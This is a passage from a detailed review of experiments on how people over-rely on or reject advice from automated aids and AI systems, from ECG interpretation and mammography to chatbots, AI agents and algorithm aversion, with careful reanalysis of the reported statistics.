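An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity, and many ECG machines print their own interpretation of the recording. Tsai and colleagues (2003) had 30 physicians read ECGs with and without the computer's interpretation. According to Goddard, when that interpretation was wrong, physicians agreed with it in 93 of 180 readings if they could see it, and reached the same wrong conclusion in 78 of 180 if they could not. Most of the 93 errors would therefore probably have happened without the computer's interpretation.

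Goddard pooled this study with three others in a systematic review written with Roudsari and Wyatt, which included 74 papers out of 13,821 retrieved.

| Study | Errors with wrong computer output | Errors without it |
|---|---|---|
| Hillson (1995), ECGs | 55 of 63 | 40 of 57 |
| Tsai (2003), ECGs | 93 of 180 | 78 of 180 |
| Sowan (2006), drug infusions | 38 of 72 | 29 of 72 |
| Southern (2009), ECGs | 45 of 112 | 25 of 98 |
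| Total | 231 of 427 | 172 of 407 |

Wrong output made errors about 26% more likely (pooled risk ratio 1.26, 95% confidence interval 1.11 to 1.44). The error rate rose by 12 percentage points, from 42% without it to 54% with it. If the ratio is right, the wrong output caused about one in five of the errors that people made with it.

Four studies are a weak basis for a general figure. Sowan's study also tested whether nurses noticed errors in infusions when the orders came from a computer instead of being handwritten, which is a slightly different question. The figures for Southern's study don't match the thesis's own description of it, but leaving them out lowers the ratio only to about 1.23.

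The review also found four studies that reported negative consultations, in which people changed a correct answer to a wrong one after consulting the system, at rates of 6%, 7%, 8% and 11%. None controlled for how often people change a correct answer without advice. The 11% comes from physicians who consulted electronic information resources of their own choosing, which is quite different from following an automated recommendation. The 7% comes from a study by Westbrook in which clinicians began with the right answer only 29% of the time. Losing 7% of all answers meant losing about a quarter of their initially correct ones, even though the system raised their overall accuracy to 50%.

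### Pathologists and a real AI system

*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) reports the pathology experiment that Jovchevski and colleagues used as evidence of misplaced trust. Twenty-eight experts first estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images on their own. At least two weeks later, they judged the same images with help from a working AI system, whose errors arose naturally because some images differed from those it had been trained on. In each round, half of the images had a time limit of ten seconds each.

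Rosbach and colleagues counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the minimum for a common DNA test. In 38 of 560 estimates, or about 7%, experts changed a correct estimate to an incorrect one, in line with a wrong AI prediction. As with the 5.2% rate in Goddard's prescribing experiment, the denominator includes many cases in which this error could not occur.

Some of the 38 changes might have happened without the AI, because experts often disagree with their own earlier judgments and nobody repeated the task unaided. Alberdi and colleagues found that readers in the British mammography trial changed about 28% of their decisions between the two conditions, although the aid had no average effect on accuracy.

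Time pressure did not make negative consultations more frequent, with 19 in each of the timed and untimed halves. The average error was larger under time pressure, at 27.8 points from the true percentage compared with 19.4 without it. But individual errors varied so widely that chance alone would produce a gap this big nearly one time in five, even if all 38 errors were independent.

There is better evidence that time pressure increased the weight the experts gave to the AI's predictions. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the prediction) to 1 (adopting it completely), their average weight rose from 0.48 without the time limit to 0.54 with it, a statistically significant difference. A weight near 0.5 does not by itself show carelessness, because averaging two independent estimates is often sensible. The experts' estimates were closer to the truth with the AI than without it.

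### How the same behaviour can produce 7% or 80%

Suppose an aid is wrong in 200 of 1,000 cases. Doctors working alone would get 110 of those 200 right. When they see the aid's wrong advice, they get 70 of those 110 wrong. Researchers could describe this result in four ways.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers lost, out of all cases | 70 of 1,000 | 7% |
| Rise in the error rate when advice is wrong | 80% − 45% | 35 points |
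| Correct answers lost, out of those at risk | 70 of 110 | 64% |
| Errors, out of cases with wrong advice | 160 of 200 | 80% |

The pathology experiment reported the first measure, and the 80% error rate for inexperienced radiologists in Dratsch's experiment is the last. Because these measures differ, the two results could be more than tenfold apart even if both groups had responded to wrong advice in the same way.

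Wrong advice can have little measurable effect on difficult cases, because many people would have been wrong anyway. In Hillson's study, 70% of the participants without a computer report made the error, so wrong reports could raise the error rate by at most 30 percentage points. Lyell's students almost never withheld a safe drug on their own, so false alarms could raise their error rate by as much as 93 points.

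Comparing only the studies with an unaided baseline removes some of these differences. The last column below shows the rise in errors divided by the share of decisions that were correct without the aid. This estimates the proportion of those correct decisions that the wrong output turned into errors.

| Error | With wrong output | Without the aid | Difference | Correct decisions lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
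| Agreeing with a wrong ECG reading (Tsai) | 52% | 43% | 8 points | 15% |
| Making the error in a wrong ECG report (Hillson) | 87% | 70% | 17 points | 57% |
| Not recalling an unmarked cancer (Alberdi and colleagues) | 79% | 54% | 25 points | 54% |
| Missing a dangerous prescription (Lyell and colleagues) | 78% | 49% | 29 points | 56% |
| Withholding a safe drug (Lyell and colleagues) | 64% | 7% | 57 points | 61% |

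Four of the five results now lie between 54% and 61%, although their differences in percentage points ranged from 17 to 57. These results do not establish a constant of human behaviour, because Hillson's figure rests on 120 participants, Alberdi's groups were not randomised, and Tsai's result is far lower than Hillson's for much the same task. But in these experiments, wrong output from an aid often eliminated about half of the correct decisions that clinicians or medical students would otherwise have made. The 2008 reanalysis found much smaller effects when experienced readers judged ordinary cases and were instructed to study the films before looking at the marks.

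### Expertise, confidence and workload

Experience seemed to give pilots little protection in the flight simulators, but it did help some clinicians. Very experienced radiologists were more than twice as accurate as inexperienced ones when the suggestion was wrong, though the gap was less than three points when it was right. Pathologists with more years in the field also gave the AI's predictions less weight. One possible reason is that any pilot can read an engine gauge, so more experience does little to help a pilot who never checks it. Reading a mammogram takes skill, and a more skilled reader is more likely to notice that a suggestion doesn't fit the image.

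People who rely less on an aid also benefit less when it is right. Goddard found that in several studies people with little experience of a task were more prone to automation bias, but they could also gain the most from the aid. In the mammography reanalysis, correct marks helped the less accurate readers, while the best 10% to 20% became more likely to dismiss moderately difficult cancers that the software had correctly marked. Alberdi and colleagues suggest that these readers may have learned from the software's many false marks to be less suspicious of a doubtful spot when it was marked. Their analysis was exploratory, but Dell'Acqua's experienced recruiters similarly resisted good advice along with bad.

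*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a trial in which a model's wrong advice misled physicians even though they had training in AI literacy as well as medicine.

Dreiseitl and Binder found in a 2005 study, reviewed by Goddard, that doctors who were less sure of their own diagnosis were more likely to accept an aid's advice. This is reasonable if their confidence reflects how often they are right. In the pathology experiment, confidence before seeing the AI was associated with slightly less reliance on it, but confidence while using it was associated with more. People may follow the AI when they feel confident, or they may feel confident because they and the AI agree.

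The evidence on workload is mixed. Lyell and Coiera concluded from their review that automation bias seems to rise with the mental load of a decision. Earlier researchers had mostly expected it only when people did several tasks at once, but they also found it in single tasks, typically diagnostic ones where the aid's output was hard to verify. For example, a radiologist reading one image without distractions can still struggle to tell that a suggestion is wrong.

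Lyell and colleagues directly tested whether workload affects automation bias. They interrupted students with a dose calculation in some scenarios, and in others raised the number of medicines from three to eight. Neither change had a significant effect. The eight-medicine scenarios may not have been hard enough to test the idea, since students without alerts missed 48.3% of the dangerous prescriptions in them, compared with 45.8% in the three-medicine ones. Adding medicines also gave students more to check without making any single check harder, because they still had to look up only one drug to test a false alarm.

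## Experiments with language models and AI agents

Each aid in the clinical experiments did one narrow job, such as marking a spot on an X-ray or warning about a drug. A language model answers almost any question in fluent prose, and an AI agent can also carry out tasks such as writing and running code. Researchers have begun to test whether people rely on these systems the way earlier users relied on alarms and instrument readings.

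### Wrong answers from a chatbot

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave people seven trick problems, each with an obvious but wrong answer. In a classic problem of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could open a chat window with OpenAI's GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some problems and the obvious wrong answer to others, chosen at random, with a short explanation each time.

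| | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| No chatbot | 45.8% |
| Chatbot available and right | 71.0% |
| Chatbot available and wrong | 31.5% |

People opened the chat on just over half of the problems. When they did, they followed the chatbot's answer 93% of the time if it was right and 80% of the time if it was wrong. The 80% overstates the chatbot's influence, because its wrong answers were the ones people tend to think of anyway.

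The fall in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is a fairer measure, but it includes many problems on which people never opened the chat. If the chatbot's wrong answers reduced accuracy only on problems where people asked it for an answer, they reduced it by about 27 percentage points on those problems. That would be 59% of the right answers these people could have given alone, assuming they were as good at the problems as the group without a chatbot.

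Shaw and Nave call this behaviour cognitive surrender, meaning that people adopt an AI's output with minimal scrutiny. They consider it broader than automation bias, which they associate with specific errors of omission and commission. But Mosier and Skitka's original definition of automation bias is not limited to such errors. The experiments also recorded only people's answers, so they can't show that people had stopped deliberating.

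People with the chatbot did better overall, although "surrender" suggests a loss. They averaged about 51% correct, compared with 46% for people without it, even though the chatbot was wrong about half the time. At the rates in the table, access to the chatbot would raise accuracy if it was right more than about 36% of the time. This threshold was usually between 70% and 80% in the earlier experiments. It is lower here because people working alone got most of the problems wrong, so wrong advice had fewer correct answers to change.

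Access to the chatbot also raised average confidence from 65% to 77%. People who happened to receive more wrong answers were not significantly less confident.

In a later experiment, Shaw and Nave paid some participants for each correct answer and told them immediately whether they were right. These participants rejected 42% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20% in the control group. But payment and feedback also made people better at solving the problems. On a problem that everyone had to solve without the chatbot, 64% of people with payment and feedback answered correctly, compared with 42% of those without. Relative to these baselines, the chatbot's wrong answers reduced correct answers by a little under 30% in both groups, so payment and feedback did little to reduce the proportional harm from wrong advice.

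Wrong advice from GPT-4o also affected physicians with AI training. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course on using language models and evaluating their output. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult GPT-4o's recommendations or conventional resources. For half of the physicians, the experimenters had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations. About 70% of the physicians consulted GPT-4o, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

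Physicians who received error-free recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those whose recommendations included errors. The leading diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second. If these averages cover all six cases, the gap in reasoning scores was about 23 points on the three cases with errors.

Both groups worked with GPT-4o, so the gap between them doesn't isolate the harm from wrong advice. Dratsch's experiment with radiologists has the same limitation. The trial also had no untrained group, so the 20 hours of training may have helped even though it did not make physicians immune to automation bias.

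### An answer to every question

A chatbot will usually answer questions on a much wider range of subjects than a system such as a prescribing alert. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested whether having an answer available stops people from admitting ignorance. In five experiments, 3,132 people were asked six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could decline to answer any of them.

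The researchers chose details that online text rarely mentions, so that the model, StepFun's Step 3.5 Flash, would invent answers. The model was wrong almost every time. In the first two experiments, people without AI declined to answer 36% and 44% of the questions, while those who could ask the model declined 6% and 3%.

The other three experiments also tested the effect of payment. People in the paid groups gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for "I don't know". In the fifth experiment, the AI's answer appeared automatically.

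| Experiment | "I don't know" without AI | "I don't know" with AI | Correct without AI | Correct with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third, unpaid | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| Third, paid | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| Fourth, unpaid | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| Fourth, paid | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Fifth, unpaid | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| Fifth, paid | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

Across the unpaid groups, access to the AI cut correct answers by about two thirds, from 27.5% to 9.2%. The AI therefore displaced answers people would have got right, as well as filling gaps in their knowledge. In the third experiment, which measured confidence on a scale from 0 to 100, access to the AI raised the average from 30 to 76 without payment and from 38 to 74 with payment.

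Payment reduced the harm to accuracy, and this effect was clear in the last two experiments. People in the paid groups also asked for advice less often when it was optional. But payment did not narrow the gap in "I don't know" answers, which stayed at around 30 percentage points in the fourth and fifth experiments. Under the payment rule, answering was worthwhile only if people were more than 50% likely to be right. At the rates in the third experiment, people with AI lost an average of 6.4 cents per question, compared with 1.3 cents for those without it.

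Marcoccia and colleagues argue that relying on the AI could not have been sensible delegation because its advice was usually wrong, but the participants did not know that. Someone whose chatbot has usually been right about trivia has good reason to prefer its answer to "I don't know". This preference seems unreasonable only in an experiment that selects questions the chatbot gets wrong.

Newer models were also more reliable on these questions. When the researchers tested GPT-5.5, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini 3.5 Flash, all three failed on the hardest question but often answered the others correctly. The experiments therefore measure what people do when a chatbot fails without their knowledge. They do not show how often this happens in ordinary use, or whether a chatbot that was usually right would reduce "I don't know" answers as much.

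### Arguments for either side

Many older aids gave only a verdict, whereas a language model can also argue for its verdict and answer objections. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested how this affects decisions that have no single right answer. In their 2026 trial, 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates what causes what, analysed data with an AI agent. They had to estimate the benefits of an advisory programme for a fictional farming cooperative and recommend whether to expand or end the programme.

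The work included four analytical decisions, each with two defensible options. *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) gives the example of measuring success by crop yield per hectare or per dollar spent. Unknown to the participants, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour for each decision.

The agent was Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.8, according to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026). The agent had hidden instructions to argue honestly, leave the data unaltered and change its position if the data clearly contradicted it.

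Participants chose the agent's option in 86% of the analytical decisions. A coin flip had picked that option, so about 50 of every 100 decisions would have matched it without any influence. The agent therefore changed about 36 of the other 50, or 72%, assuming that nobody chose the opposite option just to resist it. Its lean also made people 53 percentage points more likely to switch from a side they had already taken.

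The agent also had a randomly assigned lean on the final recommendation, but its effect of 17 percentage points was not statistically significant (p = 0.069). The agent's earlier leans on the analytical decisions may have mattered more. In an exploratory analysis, they correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation. An agent may therefore influence a conclusion without arguing for it, by influencing the choice of measures and methods.

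These results show that people deferred to the agent, but not that they made errors or over-relied on it, because neither option was wrong. Deferring may even have been reasonable, since a busy analyst gains little by resisting a good argument for one of two equally defensible methods. The trial also can't distinguish people who found the agent's arguments convincing from those who simply went along with it.

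This deference could still do harm if many analysts use the same agent. If 100 analysts would otherwise split evenly between two methods, an agent that always favors the same method would produce a split of 86 to 14. Readers might take the agreement among the 86 as strong evidence for that method, when much of it came from one model's preference. The coin flips prevented this in the trial, but a model's preferences in ordinary use are not random.

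When the researchers asked participants to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. A reviewer who read only their justifications would seldom learn that an agent had been involved. The participants may still have been aware of its influence, since people who adopt a good argument normally repeat it without naming its source. They remembered most of their decisions accurately.

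Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) presents the trial as a test of the common assumption that experts who hand work to an agent still make the decisions that matter. Anthropic makes the model, and its researchers and a member of its fellowship programme ran the trial. KIberblick points out that they registered their analysis plan only after 17 participants had started. Neither fact is likely to explain the main result, because participants were randomly assigned and choices in the analysis could not easily produce a gap as large as 86% against 50%.

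### The cost of checking

A pilot can check a fire warning by looking at a few gauges, but a person checking a chatbot's answer may have to find several sources and decide whether they support it. Some systems cite their sources to make this easier.

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested how 46 physicians in dermatology used answers from Llama-4 Scout. The physicians first answered questions alone. They then saw the model's answer with citations, judged whether each citation supported it, and could change their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Out of 736 answers, they corrected 110 wrong ones and abandoned 23 right ones.

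When Chanda's physicians were right and the AI was wrong, they abandoned their answer in 17 of 48 cases, or 35%. That is close to the share in Goddard's prescribing experiment, which used much simpler software. Chanda's physicians abandoned six other right answers, but the AI was also right in those cases, so wrong advice can't explain the changes.

The citations seem to have made a large difference. Physicians abandoned their own right answer in 15 of 23 cases when they thought at least one citation supported the AI's wrong answer, but in two of 25 when they thought none did. These physicians checked the AI's output, but the check failed because the evidence looked convincing.

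However, the numbers are small, and the experimenters did not randomly assign the supportive citations. Physicians who already found an answer plausible may have been more inclined to think its citations supported it.

Despite the help, the physicians were less accurate than the AI, which was right in 87.5% of the same decisions. Like many of the recruiters and doctors in earlier experiments, they would have done better by accepting every answer the AI gave.

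People don't always check an AI's answers, even when they are free to. In *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026), 199 people answered six factual questions with a chatbot that was wrong half the time. They could use other websites, and a browser extension recorded which ones they visited. Whether they checked depended mainly on what they already thought of chatbots, rather than on the particular answer. Some checked everything and others nothing. Consulting another AI source predicted higher accuracy, but searching the web did not.

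Disagreeing with a system can also take work, even after someone has noticed a problem. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), which the International AI Safety Report 2026 cites, studied this in an experiment with 2,784 online workers. They reviewed emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. The researchers had actually written these suggestions themselves, basing the errors on mistakes that language models had made in similar work. Half of the participants had to enter the correct figure whenever they rejected a suggestion.

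Those participants let more wrong figures through, as the cognitive-miser theory predicts. But they also rejected fewer correct ones, and their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% compared with 66%. The abstract reports only the first effect, which makes the extra work look more harmful than it was. The experiment had no unaided group, so it can't show whether the suggestions helped or harmed accuracy.

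The kind of error mattered much more. Participants caught 82% of the figures with mistyped digits and about 77% of those copied from the wrong cell of the table, but only 31% of those that broke the task's definitions. The checking rule's chance of catching an error therefore depends heavily on what a person has to know to recognise it.

Beck and colleagues also varied the first three suggestions, making them all correct for some participants and all wrong for others. This had no clear effect on later decisions, unlike the aid's early mistake in the life-support simulator. Attitudes mattered more than early experience here, since participants with a favourable view of AI missed more errors.

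For some questions, people may lack the knowledge to check the AI. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) compared online workers with GPT-5-mini on questions that ranged from specialist science to spotting deception. The AI was right on 68.9% of the questions, and the workers' majority answer was right on 49.9%. The majority was right when the AI was wrong on only 8.9% of the questions, so even someone who always chose correctly between the two answers would have scored only 77.8%. When the researchers used confidence ratings to choose between them, they scored 69.3%.

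Xu and colleagues then took the 191 questions on which the AI was least confident and showed workers its two most likely answers, with a brief explanation of each. On the test questions from this set, the workers' accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the AI's own 37.7%. The workers' accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points on questions the AI got right and by a statistically non-significant 5.3 points on those it got wrong. About two thirds of the gain came from questions the AI had answered correctly, which suggests the workers benefited mostly by adopting its right answers and seldom by catching its mistakes.

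Unlike in most earlier experiments, people did not do worse when the AI was wrong. Having two answers to compare may have protected them, since the second could be right when the first was wrong. The questions were also so hard that people would have answered few correctly without the AI, which left little room for wrong answers from it to lower their scores.

### Does fluent prose make people check less?

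These experiments provide little direct evidence that fluency makes wrong answers more convincing, though it is plausible. Marcoccia and colleagues suggest three reasons why people stopped saying "I don't know": they trusted the AI, having an answer available made it easier to commit to one, or fluent wording removed the doubt that would have made them pause. Their experiments can't distinguish between these explanations. A direct test would compare people given a wrong answer as a bare word or number with people given the same answer in a well-written paragraph. Shaw and Nave's chatbot explained every answer, so their results don't provide this comparison either.

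Yazan and colleagues varied a chatbot's tone and found that people agreed with its wrong answers more often when it was warm and friendly than when it was neutral. This shows that style can affect reliance when the answer is the same. But the study didn't isolate the effect of fluency, because the neutral chatbot could be just as fluent as the warm one.

Automation bias does not require fluent advice, since Skitka's students showed it with an aid that gave only brief instructions. Wrong advice led Shaw and Nave's chatbot users to miss an estimated 59% of the questions they would otherwise have answered correctly, which is close to the share in most of the clinical comparisons. The tasks differ too much to rule out an effect of fluency, but the similar losses do not suggest a large one.

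The clearer differences are in what people can ask for and how they can check it. Unlike a fire alarm, a language model can give people an answer when they would otherwise have none, and an agent can supply the arguments an expert later uses to defend a choice.

### Newer models

This research has included some newer models, but seldom in a way that shows whether people check them less. Chanda and colleagues found that GPT-5 with citations answered 93% of a larger set of dermatology questions correctly, but the physicians saw only Llama-4 Scout's answers. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a later trial in which 72 physicians used ChatGPT-5.1. The trial tested a remedy, so both groups received some wrong recommendations, and it can't show how much harm the wrong advice did.

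*Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026) compares an agentic AI, which showed its use of tools, with an AI that only reasoned. Physicians misplaced their trust less often with the agentic AI. However, this result concerns how they ranked the outputs, which may not match what they would do with a patient.

Planted errors make it harder to study how people rely on newer models. If experimenters insert the same mistake into an answer from GPT-4o and one from a better model, they remove the better model's main advantage, that it makes fewer mistakes. To find out whether people check a more capable model too little, researchers would have to randomly assign people to an older or a newer model, leave the models' own errors in place, and record how often people check the answers and how many errors remain in their finished work.

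## Experiments in which people reject good advice

The recruiters with the better AI, the doctors in the first block of heart sounds, and the physicians who answered dermatology questions would all have done better by accepting every answer the system gave. Many of their mistakes came from rejecting good advice, which automation bias can't explain.

Psychologists have long suspected that people resist using good formulas. In 1954 Paul Meehl reviewed 20 forecasting studies, on subjects such as parole violations and academic performance, and showed that statistical formulas predicted better than people did. The experts who had predicted less accurately were sceptical. Nobody tested this distrust in experiments until decades later.

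### Abandoning an algorithm after seeing it err

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five experiments with 2,367 people in total. In the first, 361 people acted as business school admissions officers. They read real applications from past students and predicted each student's rank among their classmates. A statistical model made predictions from the same information.

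Some participants first watched the model make 15 predictions and learned the true result after each one. Others made 15 predictions themselves, did both, or did neither. Everyone then had to choose whether a bonus of up to $10 would depend entirely on their own ten new predictions or entirely on the model's.

The model predicted the students' results more accurately than the participants did, with a correlation of 0.53 compared with 0.16. Yet people who had seen how both the model and the human forecasts performed chose the model much less often than people who had never seen it perform. The published test statistics imply a gap of roughly 40 percentage points, and one of roughly 15 points in the largest experiment, in which 1,036 people ranked US states by their number of airline passengers.

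Across the five experiments, 83% of the people who saw both forecasters saw the model make smaller errors. Among that 83% alone, the drop in support for the model was still statistically significant in three of the four experiments that tested this.

Unrealistic expectations explain part of the disappointment with the model. In the airline task, people with no experience of either forecaster expected the model to rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right, and it managed six. But they also overestimated themselves, expecting to get about 17 right when people managed two. Seeing the model's forecasts lowered confidence in the model in all four experiments that measured this, while seeing the human forecasts lowered confidence in them in only one, where the forecaster was someone other than the participant.

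It was therefore reasonable for people to lose some confidence in the model, but they did not similarly lose confidence in themselves. Even after this loss of confidence, those who had watched the model in the first experiment rated it about as highly as their own judgment. Most people who rated the two equally bet on the human.

The aversion was partial. In the largest experiment, some participants thought the model would get more states exactly right than they would. Of these, 63% chose the model if they had not seen it perform, and 55% still chose it if they had. Participants had to bet on either the model or themselves, so the experiment can't show how people would use a model whose answer they could combine with their own.

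### Giving an algorithm more weight than a person

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, let people combine their own judgment with advice. In one experiment, 202 people guessed a person's weight from a photograph. Some then learned that an algorithm had estimated 163 pounds, and others that earlier participants had, before everyone guessed again. The researchers measured how far people moved from their first guess toward the advice, on a scale from 0 (not at all) to 1 (all the way).

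On average, people moved 45% of the way towards the advice when it was labelled as coming from an algorithm and 30% when it was labelled as coming from other people. Someone who first guessed 143 pounds would typically have moved to 152 for an algorithm and 149 for other people. Logg and colleagues found the same preference when people predicted the popularity of songs and whether one person would find another attractive. When they asked 199 researchers to predict the result of the attraction experiment, the researchers expected people to favour the human advice. Darrah, Cheung and colleagues, in *Algorithm Appreciation Rather than Aversion in Judge-Advisor-Systems*, also found that people favoured algorithmic advice.

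But people can prefer an algorithm to a person without over-relying on it. To be accurate, a person should generally give one random stranger's guess a weight of about 0.5. The advice, 163 pounds, was the average of 415 people's guesses and was one pound off the truth, so people should have given it far more weight than that. Both groups gave it too little, but the group told that it came from an algorithm came closer to the right amount.

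The two papers conflict less than their titles do. As Logg and colleagues point out, participants in the 2015 control groups, who had seen no predictions, chose the model more often than the human. In Logg and colleagues' own experiments, participants preferred the algorithm less strongly when the alternative was their own estimate instead of another person's. People seem to favor algorithms at first and to favor them less after seeing them make mistakes, especially when they could rely on themselves instead.

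Another explanation for the split, which Logg and Schlund proposed in a 2024 preprint cited in *The Role of Expectations and Explicit Accuracy Information*, is the difference between hypothetical and real judgments. This can't be the whole explanation, because Dietvorst's participants were betting real money.

### Experiments with both good and bad advice

The model in Dietvorst's experiments was never worse than the participants, so the experiments could detect only under-reliance. Many of the simulator experiments could detect only over-reliance. To compare the two errors, researchers need to give the same people both right and wrong advice.

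*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports a survey experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to identify an aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They then saw a suggestion from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. Automation bias varied with participants' background in AI in a pattern like the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge are the most overconfident.

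Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, later gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with the 702 people in the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

| Easier trials with AI advice | General public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to wrong advice, out of all trials | 9.0% | 3.9% |
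| Did not switch to right advice, out of all trials | 45.1% | 44.4% |
| Switched to wrong advice, out of trials with wrong advice (model estimate) | 18.2% | 8.3% |

Kahn and colleagues conclude that both groups rejected good advice far more often than they accepted bad advice. The figures of about 45% probably can't support this. Each participant had five easier trials, and four of the nine experimental conditions involved an AI, so the two samples should have produced about 1,560 and 524 easier trials with AI advice. The percentages were calculated from 1,592 and 516 trials, so they seem to include nearly all such trials, even those in which the AI agreed with the participant's first answer. If so, a participant who was right, saw the AI agree and kept the answer would count as rejecting good advice.

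The comparison on wrong advice is more reliable. With only two answers to choose from, anyone who switched to the wrong one must have started with the right one. In the practice rounds the cadets were right 77% of the time and the public 52%, hardly better than guessing. If their first answers in the test were as accurate as in practice, wrong advice led the cadets to change about 11% of their right answers and the public to change about 35%.

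Something other than military training may explain the difference, because the cadets also knew more about AI, took the test three years later and were all at one American institution. People who do little better than guessing also have a good reason to accept advice, although practice scores did not predict who followed the AI's mistakes.

Neither group switched significantly more often for the AI than for the human analyst. The cadets switched nearly twice as often for an adviser that had "undergone extensive testing" as for one still in testing, while the public sample switched almost equally often for both.

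### Quiz teams with two AI advisers

In *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026), 23 experienced quiz players competed in teams, each with two AI agents. For one type of question, the players agreed on an answer, saw each agent's answer with an explanation and a confidence score, and then gave a final answer.

Unlike most people in the earlier experiments, these participants were more accurate with the AI than the AI could have been alone. Their accuracy rose from 42.8% to 81.7%. They would have reached 77.6% if they had known which of their two agents to believe on every question and had always accepted its answer.

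When a team's first answer was wrong and an agent offered the right one, the team failed to take it in 3.9% of 998 cases. When the first answer was right, the team dropped it for an agent's wrong answer in 1.7% of 666 cases. (Together these groups exceed the 1,440 answers that Gor and colleagues report, so the exact counts are uncertain.)

The 1.7% figure understates how easily the teams were misled, because in 604 of the 666 cases at least one agent agreed with the team's right answer. In the other 62 cases, where neither agent agreed, teams gave up the right answer 12.9% of the time.

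The 3.9% is just as hard to interpret. About 20 of the 39 missed chances came from only 31 cases in which one agent supported the team's wrong answer while the other had the right one. Gor and colleagues count these as under-reliance because the team rejected a correct suggestion. But the team also accepted an incorrect one, so the same decision could count as over-reliance.

On another type of question, the agents could answer by themselves unless the team muted them. One agent answered "Willy Wonka" with 90% confidence when the answer was Christ, and its team muted it immediately. Teams usually waited longer. 73% of muting decisions came later than the best possible moment and 18% came earlier, with the early ones almost ten questions too soon in a game of twenty. This standard is harsh because it assumes that teams knew in advance how each agent would perform. Even so, teams' mistakes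 in muting agents mostly came from trusting them too much, although their mistakes in adopting answers mostly came from trusting them too little.

### The same mark from a colleague or an AI

Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, asked 1,339 Greek teachers to review a mark of 5 out of 10, labelled as either a colleague's or an AI's. A list showed them which of the exercise's five answers were correct, so they could work out that the fair mark was 8 in one version and 2 in the other. They then gave their own mark.

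| Average distance from the fair mark | Colleague's mark | AI's mark |
|---|---|---|
| Mark of 5 was too harsh (fair mark 8) | 1.38 points | 1.58 points |
| Mark of 5 was too lenient (fair mark 2) | 1.93 points | 1.81 points |

Teachers corrected overly harsh marks less when the marks were labelled as coming from an AI than when they were labelled as coming from a colleague. After statistical adjustment, the gap for these marks was 0.30 points, or 22%, larger with the AI label. The label made no significant difference for overly lenient marks.

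The AI label had a small effect compared with how far teachers' marks remained from the correct one under either label. A teacher who left the mark at 5 would have been three points off, and the average teacher was still between 1.4 and 1.9 points off. Some of that gap may reflect teachers' own ideas about fair marking, because nobody graded the exercise without seeing a mark first. But if teachers also stay too close to a colleague's wrong mark, comparing human and AI advice will miss most of their over-reliance on the AI.

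Goulas and colleagues attribute much of the effect on harsh marks to a belief that the AI was more able. But they also report that teachers rated the AI as less able than the human grader in both versions, so this explanation is doubtful. The teachers' willingness to let AI grade averaged −1.03 on a scale from −5 to +5, so people can evidently defer to an AI's mark while disliking the idea of AI marking.

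Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, in *Human-AI interactions in public sector decision-making* (2022), tested citizens and civil servants and found little general automation bias. They did find some tendency to follow advice selectively when it matched stereotypes. A person with this tendency may accept wrong advice that fits a stereotype and reject correct advice that contradicts it.

### What tips people one way or the other

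One cause of the difference is whether people learn that the system has failed. Dietvorst's participants saw the true result after every prediction. Most participants in experiments on wrong advice got no such feedback, so the aid's errors did not lower their trust in it.

Whether losing trust in a system is a mistake depends on how well it performs afterwards. Students in the life-support simulator who had seen an early wrong diagnosis were less likely to accept a later wrong one, which looks like vigilance. Dietvorst's participants reacted to errors in much the same way, but their model continued to outperform them, so losing trust in it cost them money. Early errors don't always have this effect. Beck's online workers behaved much the same whether the first three suggestions were all correct or all wrong.

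Confidence in one's own answer has stronger support. The quiz teams' errors divide sharply by how sure they were before they saw any advice.

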